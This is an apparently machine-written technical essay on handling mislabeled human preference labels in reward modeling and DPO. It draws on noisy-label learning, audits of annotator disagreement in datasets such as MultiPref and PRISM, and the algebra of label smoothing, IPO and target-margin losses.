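# Handling mislabeled human preferences with methods from noisy-label learning

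## Preference pairs, reward scores and what counts as a wrong label

Preference training is a late stage of building a language model, in which developers adjust the model's behavior using comparisons between responses. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labeler may be a person or another language model. Developers use comparisons because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal answer or score a single one.

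Some preference labels are wrong because raters lose attention, pick the longer answer out of habit, or have to choose between two answers of equal quality. Standard training treats every label as correct, so the wrong ones teach the model the wrong preferences. Researchers in preference training have mostly responded by softening the training objective. Noisy-label learning, an older field, developed different methods for the same problem in image classification. Neither group has the true labels, and the most readily available evidence about which labels are wrong is the predictions of the model being trained. A method that relies on those predictions may correct the data, but it may also just make the labels agree with the model, including where the model is wrong.

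### From comparisons to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used an influential version of this method to train simulated robots and Atari players in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward model, a network that scores each clip, to these choices and trained the agent to earn high scores. The same method, with written responses in place of clips, became the standard way to align language models and is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

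The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. The chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

A score gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the chance, so a score has no meaning by itself.

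The margin, h, is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. It is negative when the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(h) over all pairs. This loss is 0.13 for a pair with h = 2 and 2.13 for a pair with h = −2.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Reinforcement learning on a reward model normally carries a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, and a constant β sets the strength of that penalty. The best language model π under the penalty satisfies

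r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is awkward to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. It cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, which leaves

h = β log [π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)].

The change in a response's log-probability since the start of training thus serves as its score, and the same loss, −log σ(h), trains the language model directly. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). With β = 0.1, a margin of h = 2 means that the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. This is less extreme than it sounds for responses hundreds of words long, because small changes in the probability of each word multiply.

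### How hard a wrong label pushes

The derivative of σ(h) is σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), so the derivative of −log σ(h) is −(1 − σ(h)). Training raises h, with a gradient of size 1 − σ(h), which is one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. At h = 2, where the model gives the recorded choice the higher probability, the gradient's size is 0.12. It is more than seven times as large, 0.88, at h = −2, where the model gives the recorded choice the lower probability.

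In DPO this number multiplies the change to both log-probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues annotate it as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", which is accurate if the label is right. If the label is flipped, meaning that it names the worse response as the better one, the weight can be high because the reward estimate is right. Nothing in the loss distinguishes the two cases. Removing the weight is not a solution, because in their experiments the language model could degenerate without it.

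The imbalance between correct and flipped pairs grows during training. DPO starts with the trained model identical to the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. Suppose that one label in ten is flipped and that the model has learned to favor the better response in every pair by a margin of 2. Each correct pair then has a weight of 0.12 and each flipped pair a weight of 0.88, so the flipped pairs supply about 45% of the total weight.

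For a group of pairs that the model treats alike, the pushes towards each response eventually balance. If a fraction p of the labels favors response A, the average push towards A is p(1 − σ(h)) − (1 − p)σ(h), which simplifies to p − σ(h). It reaches zero when the model's predicted probability, σ(h), equals the observed share, p. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the margin h settles at about 2.2 and the ranking stays correct, so the effect is fairly benign. Flips do more harm when the network is large enough to learn the wrong labels of individual pairs, or when the flips cluster on one kind of pair and form a local majority.

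### Four things called noise

Papers on noisy preferences use the word "noise" for several conditions that call for different treatment. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split the error in a human label into parts due to the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and temporary circumstances such as fatigue. They also allow for tasks in which each annotator has their own true answer. Their scheme suggests four conditions when applied to preference pairs.

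The simplest kind of wrong label is a slip. In one illustration, the same person marks the statement that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true once and false another time. The person's opinion has not changed, so asking again, or asking several people, will usually expose the mistake, and reversing the label is the right fix.

Reversing the label can't correct a tie that was forced into a choice, because neither response is better. The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for "equally good". Christiano and colleagues let their raters give that answer and recorded it as half a vote for each clip, but many later datasets keep only a winner and a loser. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out that if the true preference is 50–50, the ideal margin is zero, and a label in either direction pushes the model away from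 it. When they added near-identical pairs to ordinary DPO training on translation and summarization, performance fell. Developers often discard such pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. Extensions of Bradley–Terry dating from the late 1960s instead give ties their own probability, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that leaving ties out also distorts the measured strength of preference.

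Raters also disagree because their preferences differ. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words of considerations and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the recipient. Some raters prefer the longer answer and some the shorter. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which gives this example, traced most disagreements in two human-labeled datasets to matters such as verbosity, format and unclear prompts, and only a minority to annotators' errors. A single recorded label hides these disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that major public preference datasets hold either one annotator's judgment or a consensus, and argues that such variation should not be eliminated. A method that "corrects" the minority's labels to match the majority's treats a difference in taste as an error.

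Systematic bias causes the most trouble for the methods compared here. A rater who mistakes length or a confident tone for quality will do so repeatedly, and so will other raters with the same habit. Chew and colleagues illustrate this kind of stable error with an annotator who lacks medical knowledge and rejects a true claim about vitamin D both times they label it. Collecting repeated labels does not average out errors that the raters share. A model trained on these labels also learns the bias as if it were a preference. It then gives the biased labels large positive margins and small losses, so any test that looks for labels the model contradicts will treat them as clean.

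### Surprising labels that are not mistakes

Bradley–Terry implies that some labels will favor the lower-scored response even when raters are attentive, unbiased and share one set of values. When the two scores differ by 1, this happens 27% of the time. These labels can be called flips, but they aren't errors. The reward model learns the size of the gap from how often they occur.

Papers differ on what counts as a wrong label. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define two kinds of noisy data. In the first, each label flips with a fixed probability ε. In the second, the score difference is divided by a constant ω before σ converts it to a label probability, so a larger ω brings the labels closer to coin tosses. When ω = 1, the second kind is the Bradley–Terry model, so what they call noise is the standard model's description of normal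 judgment.

A simulation by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* illustrates how large the effect can be. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a single small language model, formed 300,000 pairs, and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human labeler. They made one set of labels by always choosing the higher-scored response and another by drawing each label from the Bradley–Terry model with the same scores. The two sets disagreed on 33.6% of the pairs.

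So a third of the labels contradict the ranking, even though the dataset contains no slips, bias or differences of taste. A reward model that recovered the true scores perfectly would agree with only about 66% of these labels. If a cleaning method removed or reversed every label that this model contradicts, the resulting labels would be unanimous, and the loss would keep falling as every margin grew towards infinity. The cleaned data would preserve the ranking but lose the information about how much better one response is than another.

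The 33.6% figure assumes that every pair has a score gap of 0.68. This gap is small, but responses that one model writes to the same prompt do tend to be close in quality. The figure also depends on the units of the reward model. If all scores were twice as large, the uniform gap would be 1.36 and the figure would be about 20%. The calculation shows that a high rate of surprising labels is, by itself, weak evidence of bad labeling, but because it depends on these assumptions, it does not estimate how often human raters err.

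Real mistakes come on top of this. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models labeling in two stages. A rater first chooses response A with probability p, given by the Bradley–Terry model, and the label then flips with probability ε. The recorded label favors A with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). If p is 0.80 and ε is 0.10, this is 0.74. A dataset with no flips and p = 0.74 would look the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the two explanations if all the pairs share the same p.

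Random variation in preference and reversed labels are easiest to tell apart on pairs with a very clear winner. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a random answer into their reward model, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero as the difference becomes extreme. At a score gap of 6, plain Bradley–Terry predicts a label against the better response about once in 400 pairs, and their adjusted version about once in 19. A surprising label on such a pair is probably a slip if the gap is real, but in practice the gap is the model's own estimate. The flip rate ε in a correction method usually covers only reversed labels, so counting every label that disagrees with a ranking will overstate it.

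### Noisy-label learning and the remedies

Noisy-label learning deals with classifiers whose training labels may differ from the true ones. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveys 62 methods and cites error rates between 8.0% and 38.5% in real datasets. The main danger is memorization, because a deep network can fit an entire training set whatever share of its labels is wrong, and it then does badly on new examples. A preference pair fits this setting as a problem with two classes, "first response better" and "second response better". Since the order of the responses is arbitrary, a single flip rate can replace the usual table of error rates between classes. The fit is imperfect because a photograph of a dog has one true class, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model even the clean label of a preference pair is random.

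The field's other basic distinction is between random noise, where every label has the same chance of error, and noise that depends on the example, as when a doctor misreads a blurry X-ray more often than a sharp one. In preference data, the second kind is pair-dependent noise. Xu and colleagues let the probability of a flipped label vary with the responses' length, how predictable their text is, and the size of the margin. Evidence from images favors example-dependent noise. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) tested Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. If the errors had been random within each class, no classifier could have predicted the noisy labels of unseen photographs with an error rate much below 38%. Theirs reached 16%, so it had learned the pattern of mistakes and reproduced it on new images.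 The type of noise also matters when researchers compare remedies. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) found that two popular methods failed when degraded inputs had caused the errors, but not when unreliable raters had caused a similar amount of noise.

Seven remedies recur in the two literatures:

- Label smoothing trains towards a target such as 90%, instead of 100%, for the recorded label; in DPO it goes by the name of conservative DPO, or cDPO.
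- A target margin is a gap that the loss requires the margin to exceed, either the same for all pairs or larger for the clearer ones.
- Confidence weighting multiplies a pair's loss by how sure some model is about which response is better.
- Noise-rate correction rewrites the loss so that its average over noisy labels equals its average over clean ones, given the flip rate; the DPO version is robust DPO, or rDPO.
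- Robust losses limit the influence of pairs that the model strongly contradicts.
- Small-loss selection keeps the examples that a model already fits well, on the theory that networks learn wrong labels later than right ones.
- Per-pair relabeling estimates whether each label is right, reversed or a tie and changes the training signal to match, as Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, do using the margin of the model in training.

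## Audits of real preference labels

Papers on noisy preferences often start from the claim that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy, but most of the studies behind it did not measure how often labels were flipped. The rate matters when choosing a method, because one configured for one flipped label in three will override raters' labels far more often than one configured for one in twenty.

### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

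Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, give this range and support it with a table of earlier results. They call a preference noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice. The table, however, mixes three quantities: how often people disagree with each other (19–37%), how often AI judges disagree with people (15–41%), and how often reward models disagree with human labels (21–37%). The reward models' "noise rate" therefore includes any cases where the model is right and the human label is wrong.

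The figure for people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 labelers compared six models' answers to 80 questions. Gao and colleagues describe the labelers as crowd workers, but most were graduate students. When two labelers both picked a winner, they agreed 81% of the time and disagreed 19% of the time. When ties were included as a third possible answer, agreement fell to 63% and disagreement rose to 37%. The 37% therefore includes cases in which one labeler slightly preferred one answer and another labeler saw a tie.

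Estimating an error rate from disagreement requires further assumptions. If every pair had a right answer and two raters made mistakes independently at the same rate e, they would disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this to 0.19 gives an error rate of about 11%, a little over half the quoted figure. The estimate would be lower if some disagreements reflected differences of taste, and higher if raters tended to make the same mistakes, since shared mistakes don't appear as disagreement.

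The MT-Bench researchers also showed labelers GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. The labelers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some may have deferred to a fluent explanation, but many of the disputed labels evidently did not reflect firm opinions. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when the two models being compared were closely matched, and nearly 100% of the time when they were very unequal. This pattern is consistent with pair-dependent noise, in which doubtful labels are concentrated on the hard pairs.

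Rater agreement also depends on the instructions. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, was built with 70 full-time crowdworkers. The researchers at first had to discard much of the ranking data because people disagreed about what counts as a harmless response, which they attributed to their own overly simple criteria. After they revised the criteria and began discussing the workers' questions almost daily, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. Part of that gain may have come from workers learning which answers the researchers wanted. Even so, a "noise rate" from the first weeks would have reflected flaws in the instructions as much as mistakes by the raters.

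Automatic audits cost less, but they record only that a model disagrees with a label, which is the same evidence a self-confirming method would act on. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels which a model's predictions contradict, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. The SHP figure can't be a rate of random flips. If 48% of labels were flipped at random, no model could predict new SHP labels much better than chance, yet Gao and colleagues cite a reward model that contradicts them only 26.3% of the time. A likelier cause is that Pan and colleagues model each response separately, so the predictions Cleanlab uses don't take the rival response into account.

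### Why annotators split

In *Diverging Preferences*, the source of the necklace example, Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets that keep every annotator's answer. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who could also call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as split when annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are split. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively. Because MultiPref records ties, it is also well suited to testing methods that try to detect them, such as the one by Cho and colleagues.

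The researchers read samples of split pairs and noted every cause they saw, so the columns below can add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out the less common causes.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
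| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row comes closest to counting rater mistakes, but it covers faults in the responses, such as invented facts. Some annotators miss such a fault and others notice it but care less about it, so not every split in this row contains a wrong label. The other rows can include rater mistakes, because the coders could see how two responses differed but not why an annotator chose one of them. A careless click between a long and a short answer looks just like a disagreement about verbosity. Agreement between the coders was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study gives good evidence that splits have plausible causes other than error, but weaker evidence about how many splits those causes explain.

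The scores of ordinary reward models do not reveal which pairs split the annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on the two datasets and tested whether a small margin, the gap between the two responses' scores, marks a pair as split. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random split pair has a smaller margin than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not help. Such training fits a predicted probability to the share of votes across all the pairs that the model treats alike, and these models apparently did not learn to treat split pairs differently from agreed ones. A large margin is therefore poor evidence that people agree about a pair, which is a problem for any remedy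 that uses margins to measure confidence.

A reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response, and learns from the full distribution of annotators' answers, did somewhat better. It reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. These scores are too low for a reliable detector, and training the model requires several labels per pair.

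The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, about as often as in pairs with clear agreement (73%), and in 43% of the pairs that most annotators had called a tie. When annotators disagreed over a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Labels from such a judge would look cleaner than labels from people because the judge would have applied a single policy to the contested cases.

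Data preparation also hides disagreement. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, excludes pairs with close scores on the grounds that they tend to be noisy. An audit of such data therefore underestimates how much the annotators disagreed.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Differences in taste explain disagreement between two people better than they explain one person giving the same response two very different scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such inconsistent scores in two datasets of ratings out of 100. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 comparisons between near-identical exchanges (20%). In the second dataset, which Li, Mire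 and colleagues (2026) built for *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. There, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons between prompts of similar meaning (36%).

These rates depend heavily on the counting method. A robustness check in the same paper, using the same similarity threshold on 43,933 PRISM comparisons, gives a rate of 55%. The rates also don't translate directly into flipped preferences, because a response that scores 90 one day and 70 the next still beats a rival that scores 40.

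In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 57% of these cases were "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion on the matter. They attributed 32% to preferences raters formed on the spot, as when someone rated a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model at 87 and later at 54. Another 9% looked like confusion about the task. All 44 cases were selected because the ratings were inconsistent, so the percentages show the mix of kinds of inconsistency, not how often raters are inconsistent.

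Filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%, although Ghafouri and colleagues report 18.6%. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median of an inconsistency score, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and took the majority label, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Keeping only the more consistent half produced the 17 changes, and keeping only the less consistent half changed the labels of 11 prompts. The published figure appears to combine the two counts, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

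Even that number comes from an unusual set of prompts. Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases, so they aimed to draw 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels. An average rating near 50 easily crosses the threshold, so averaging only a random half of the raters would also flip some labels.

The inconsistency score compares how much a rater's scores vary within one harm theme, such as self-harm, with how much a random selection of the same rater's scores varies. A more serious problem is that a theme in PluriHarms can contain both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who tells them apart will look less consistent than one who marks the whole theme as harmful. This could explain part of the paper's finding that consistent raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the gap to a bias towards leniency among unreliable raters, but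 their filter may also be removing people who read the prompts more closely. They leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

### Errors that raters share

Consistency checks cannot catch a habit that consistent raters share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such habits in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, a mixture of several datasets that developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one response used a list-like structure, it was labeled as preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These are not error rates, since lists can be clearer and a technical answer can be better informed.

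To separate style from quality, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. People still tended to like the structured versions, and the preferences of reward models trained on the Skywork data differed from the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon, they differed in more than half. The training labels favored both lists and jargon. Favoring lists seems to reflect a real preference, while favoring jargon probably came from something that accompanies jargon in ordinary answers, and the researchers could not have found this difference using the training labels alone.

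Across the study's five features (the others were length, vagueness and agreement with the user), the average correlation on the rewritten pairs was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. Training appears to have turned a slight bias in the labels into a strong one in the models, and weighting pairs by such a model's confidence could strengthen it further.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could be another shared source of error. Raters under prolonged strain might come to favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper has no measurements of preference raters, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. It proposes an audit and calculates how much a small bias would matter.

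Suppose that a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in the altered state, and that this state raises the chance of choosing a certain response from p₀ to p₀ + δ. The chance across all labels is then p₀ + fδ. A reward model that fits these probabilities exactly changes its score gap by

Δr = log[(p₀ + fδ) / (1 − p₀ − fδ)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the probability for an even choice rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the score gap grows by 0.12. The same 0.03 increase from 0.90 adds 0.39 to the gap, because near certainty a small change in probability requires a large change in score. Optimizing a language model against these scores multiplies the odds of the favored response by e^(Δr/β), where β is the same penalty strength as in DPO. At β = 0.1, the 0.12 increase multiplies the odds by about 3.3.

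The shift fδ does not shrink as more raters contribute. Shared conditions also make raters' errors correlated, so a large workforce provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the bias harder to estimate, but not larger. All these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters. With rater identities and timestamps, an auditor could look for preferences that drift during a session or change together across raters.

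### Error, trade-off or minority view

The number of UltraFeedback labels counted as doubtful depends heavily on the definition. Cleanlab flagged 6% of the dataset. GPT-4 had labeled the data by judging instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found explicit conflicts between preferences in nearly 30% of samples. The paper defines such conflicts as arising mainly from poor data rather than real trade-offs between the aspects, but this assumption is often doubtful. An answer that admits uncertainty can be more honest but less helpful than a confident guess. Both judgments are then correct, and someone has to decide which quality matters more.

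Disagreement with an external standard does not always mean that a label is wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares people's choices about the behavior of a simulated robot hand with the reward function for the task. The choices contradict the reward in 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in another, and the paper calls the labels exceptionally noisy. But random choices would contradict the reward only half the time, so careless mistakes alone cannot explain these rates. The raters probably valued something that the reward function omits or penalizes. The comparison alone cannot show whether their choices or the reward function better reflect good performance.

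When a pair has only one label, a flipped label looks the same as a sincere minority view. Repeated labels can distinguish slips from settled opinions, but exposing a bias that raters share requires either controlled pairs, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, or a standard that the raters did not set. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 annotations would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget, but the most widely used preference datasets don't include repeated questions.

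### The case against cleaning split pairs

If annotators disagree mostly because their tastes differ, relabeling the minority's choices erases real preferences. Li and colleagues found that people's harm ratings varied with their education, politics and experience of online abuse, and that some of these traits mattered more for certain kinds of harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review earlier work in which models that kept each annotator's perspective separate could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

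Ghafouri and colleagues reply that an answer deserves this protection only if it reflects a preference. If someone rates the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100, those ratings do not express a minority view. They would exclude or downweight such answers, rewrite confusing questions, and keep the differences that persist when people answer the same question again. The PluriHarms results are compatible with this reply, because raters' recorded traits explain only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explain 27%. Traits that the survey did not record may explain some of the rest.

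In practice, a deployed model has to do something when users disagree, so developers often choose a fixed policy, such as refusing whenever some users think the model should. Zhang and colleagues accept that such policies are reasonable and propose identifying split pairs so developers can remove them or treat them separately in training.

Neither reply justifies reversing the minority's label. When a pair has several labels, developers can train on the vote shares, so that a 3–1 split becomes a target of 75%. This keeps the disagreement in the data, but standard reward models fail to learn it from individual labels, which suggests that the model may need to change too. Most pairs have only one label, so developers may suspect a split but cannot confirm it. They can still trust the label a little less, most simply by using label smoothing.

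## What the mathematics says about label smoothing and target margins

Label smoothing trains the model to be less confident in each label, and a target margin trains it to be more confident. Both are small changes to the standard loss, −log σ(h), so a few lines of algebra show how each affects a flipped pair.

### Smoothing puts a ceiling on the margin

The standard loss treats the recorded label as certain. Smoothing gives that label a probability of 1 − ε and gives the remaining ε to the opposite label, so the loss for one pair becomes

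(1 − ε)(−log σ(h)) + ε(−log σ(−h)).

Eric Mitchell proposed the DPO version, cDPO, in a 2023 note. The derivative of the first term with respect to h is −(1 − ε)(1 − σ(h)), the derivative of the second is εσ(h), and their sum simplifies to σ(h) − (1 − ε). Training moves h in the opposite direction, so the push on the margin is

1 − ε − σ(h).

Label smoothing subtracts ε from the ordinary push on the margin h, leaving 1 − σ(h) − ε. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) also shows this. The push reaches zero when σ(h) = 1 − ε, or h = log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, that is log 9, or about 2.2, so training moves every margin toward 2.2, whatever the two responses contain.

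Under the standard loss, no finite margin minimizes the loss on a single label. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that a model can match a target of 100% only with an infinite margin. A network large enough to memorize individual pairs will therefore keep widening the margin on a flipped label it has already learned, and smoothing stops this.

It is tempting to think that setting ε = 0.1 undoes the effect of 10% flips, but it adds to that effect. For a group of pairs that the model treats alike, the standard loss brings the predicted probability of response A to p, the share of labels that favor A. Smoothing brings it to

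p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the prediction is 0.82, and the margin is 1.5 instead of 2.2. The label flips have already lowered the prediction to 0.90, and smoothing lowers it further.

Label smoothing multiplies the prediction's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the prediction stays on the same side of 50% as the majority of the labels. If raters mistake length for quality and flip 60% of the labels on one kind of pair, a smoothed model still learns the wrong ranking, though with less confidence.

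The distinction is easy to miss in practice. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, describes the smoothing setting as the probability that a label is noisy, with a default of 0. The same setting supplies the flip rate for rDPO, a different loss.

### IPO stops at a fixed margin

Identity preference optimization (IPO) also gives each pair a finite resting point, but by a different route. It drops the logistic function and penalizes the squared distance between the margin and a constant. With β included in the margin, as above, the loss is

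(h − 1/2)².

The IPO loss often appears in papers in terms of the raw difference in log-probability changes, with 1/(2τ) as the target and τ in the role of β. At τ = 0.1 the target is a difference of 5, whereas the cDPO loss with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 is minimized at a difference of about 22. With the same β, cDPO would need ε of about 0.38 to lower that minimum to 5.

For a group of similar pairs, IPO settles at a margin of h = p − 1/2. If every label in the group favors A, the margin is 0.5, and if 10% of them are flipped, it is 0.4. Flips shrink the margin in proportion to their number, and the ranking again follows the majority.

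A single pair that the model contradicts has more influence under IPO than under the standard loss. IPO's push is 2(1/2 − h), which keeps growing as the margin h becomes more negative. Between h = 0, where training starts, and h = −2, the standard push rises from 0.5 to 0.88, while IPO's rises from 1 to 5. In practice IPO's margins stay small, so few pairs get that far from their target.

Despite its finite target, IPO has not outperformed DPO on ordinary data. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with each method and scored the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10. IPO scored 6.50 and DPO 7.40. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four models, averaging three win rates from two other benchmarks. IPO tied with DPO on one model and lost on the other three.

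### A target margin asks for more

A target margin m enters the loss as an offset:

−log σ(h − m).

The push is 1 − σ(h − m), the same as the standard loss would apply to a pair whose margin was smaller by m. Training continues past the target, because the push is still 0.5 at h = m and shrinks gradually above that but never reaches zero. A single label therefore again has no finite optimum.

If every label in a group has the same target margin m, the learned margin h settles where p(1 − σ(h − m)) = (1 − p)σ(h + m). With p = 0.9 and m = 1, this gives h = 3.1 and a predicted probability of 0.96. For the same labels, the predicted probability is 0.90 under the standard loss and 0.82 under label smoothing.

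The rise to 0.96 is an improvement if the dissenting 10% are slips, but it makes the model overconfident if they are sincere preferences.

### Two pairs under three losses

The table gives the push on a pair at h = 2, where the model agrees with the label, and on a pair at h = −2, where it contradicts the label with the same confidence. The last column gives the share of the total push from flipped pairs in the earlier example, where one label in ten is flipped and the model favors every better response by 2.

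| Loss | Push at h = 2 | Push at h = −2 | Share of push from flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 82% |
| Target margin, m = 1 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 28% |

Smoothing barely reduces the push on the contradicted pair. It subtracts 0.1 from both pushes, which removes most of the small one but only about a ninth of the large one, so the flipped pairs' share of the total rises from 45% to 82%. Halving the push on the contradicted pair would take ε = 0.44, and then no pair's margin would settle above 0.24. With ε = 0.1, smoothing does stop a memorized flip's margin from growing past 2.2.

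A target margin has the opposite effects. The flips' share falls to 28%, but only because the push from correct pairs more than doubles. The flipped pair also gets a stronger push, which grows with the target and reaches 0.99 at m = 3. If the network memorizes the flip, the harm also goes further, because the push on the flip drops to 0.12 at h = 2 under the standard loss but not until h = 5 with a target of 3. Large targets are therefore safe only on correctly labeled pairs.

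*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues) places DPO and IPO in a single family of losses built from convex functions of the margin. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so the push never gets weaker as the margin becomes more negative. Label smoothing and target margins keep the loss convex, so for any choice of ε or m, a label that the model contradicts strongly gets at least as much push as one that it contradicts mildly.

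The derivation by Chowdhury and colleagues shows where smoothing loses the ability to discount such labels. They start from the probability of the recorded label when labels flip at rate ε, which gives the loss

−log[(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)].

This loss is not convex. With ε = 0.1, its gradient magnitude is 0.10 at a margin of h = 2 and 0.43 at h = −2, but it falls to 0.05 by h = −5 because the label is by then more likely to have been flipped. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 has the same form, since it assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Moving the logarithm inside the average gives cDPO's loss, which is an upper bound on this one. The bound is exact at h = 0 and loosest for pairs with extreme margins, where reducing the gradient on probable flips matters most.

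When a model is confidently wrong about a pair, it discounts a correct label just as readily, whereas under label smoothing the correct label keeps most of its corrective effect.

### Where the target margin comes from

A target margin m can carry information about which labels to trust only if it varies from pair to pair, and how much it helps depends on where m comes from. When training starts and every margin is zero, the push on a pair is σ(m), which is 0.5 without a target and approaches 1 as the target grows. A target can therefore at most double a pair's initial influence. If the correct labels get the large targets, they can outweigh almost twice as many flipped labels, but if the flipped labels get them, the flips can prevail even when they make up only slightly more than a third of the data.

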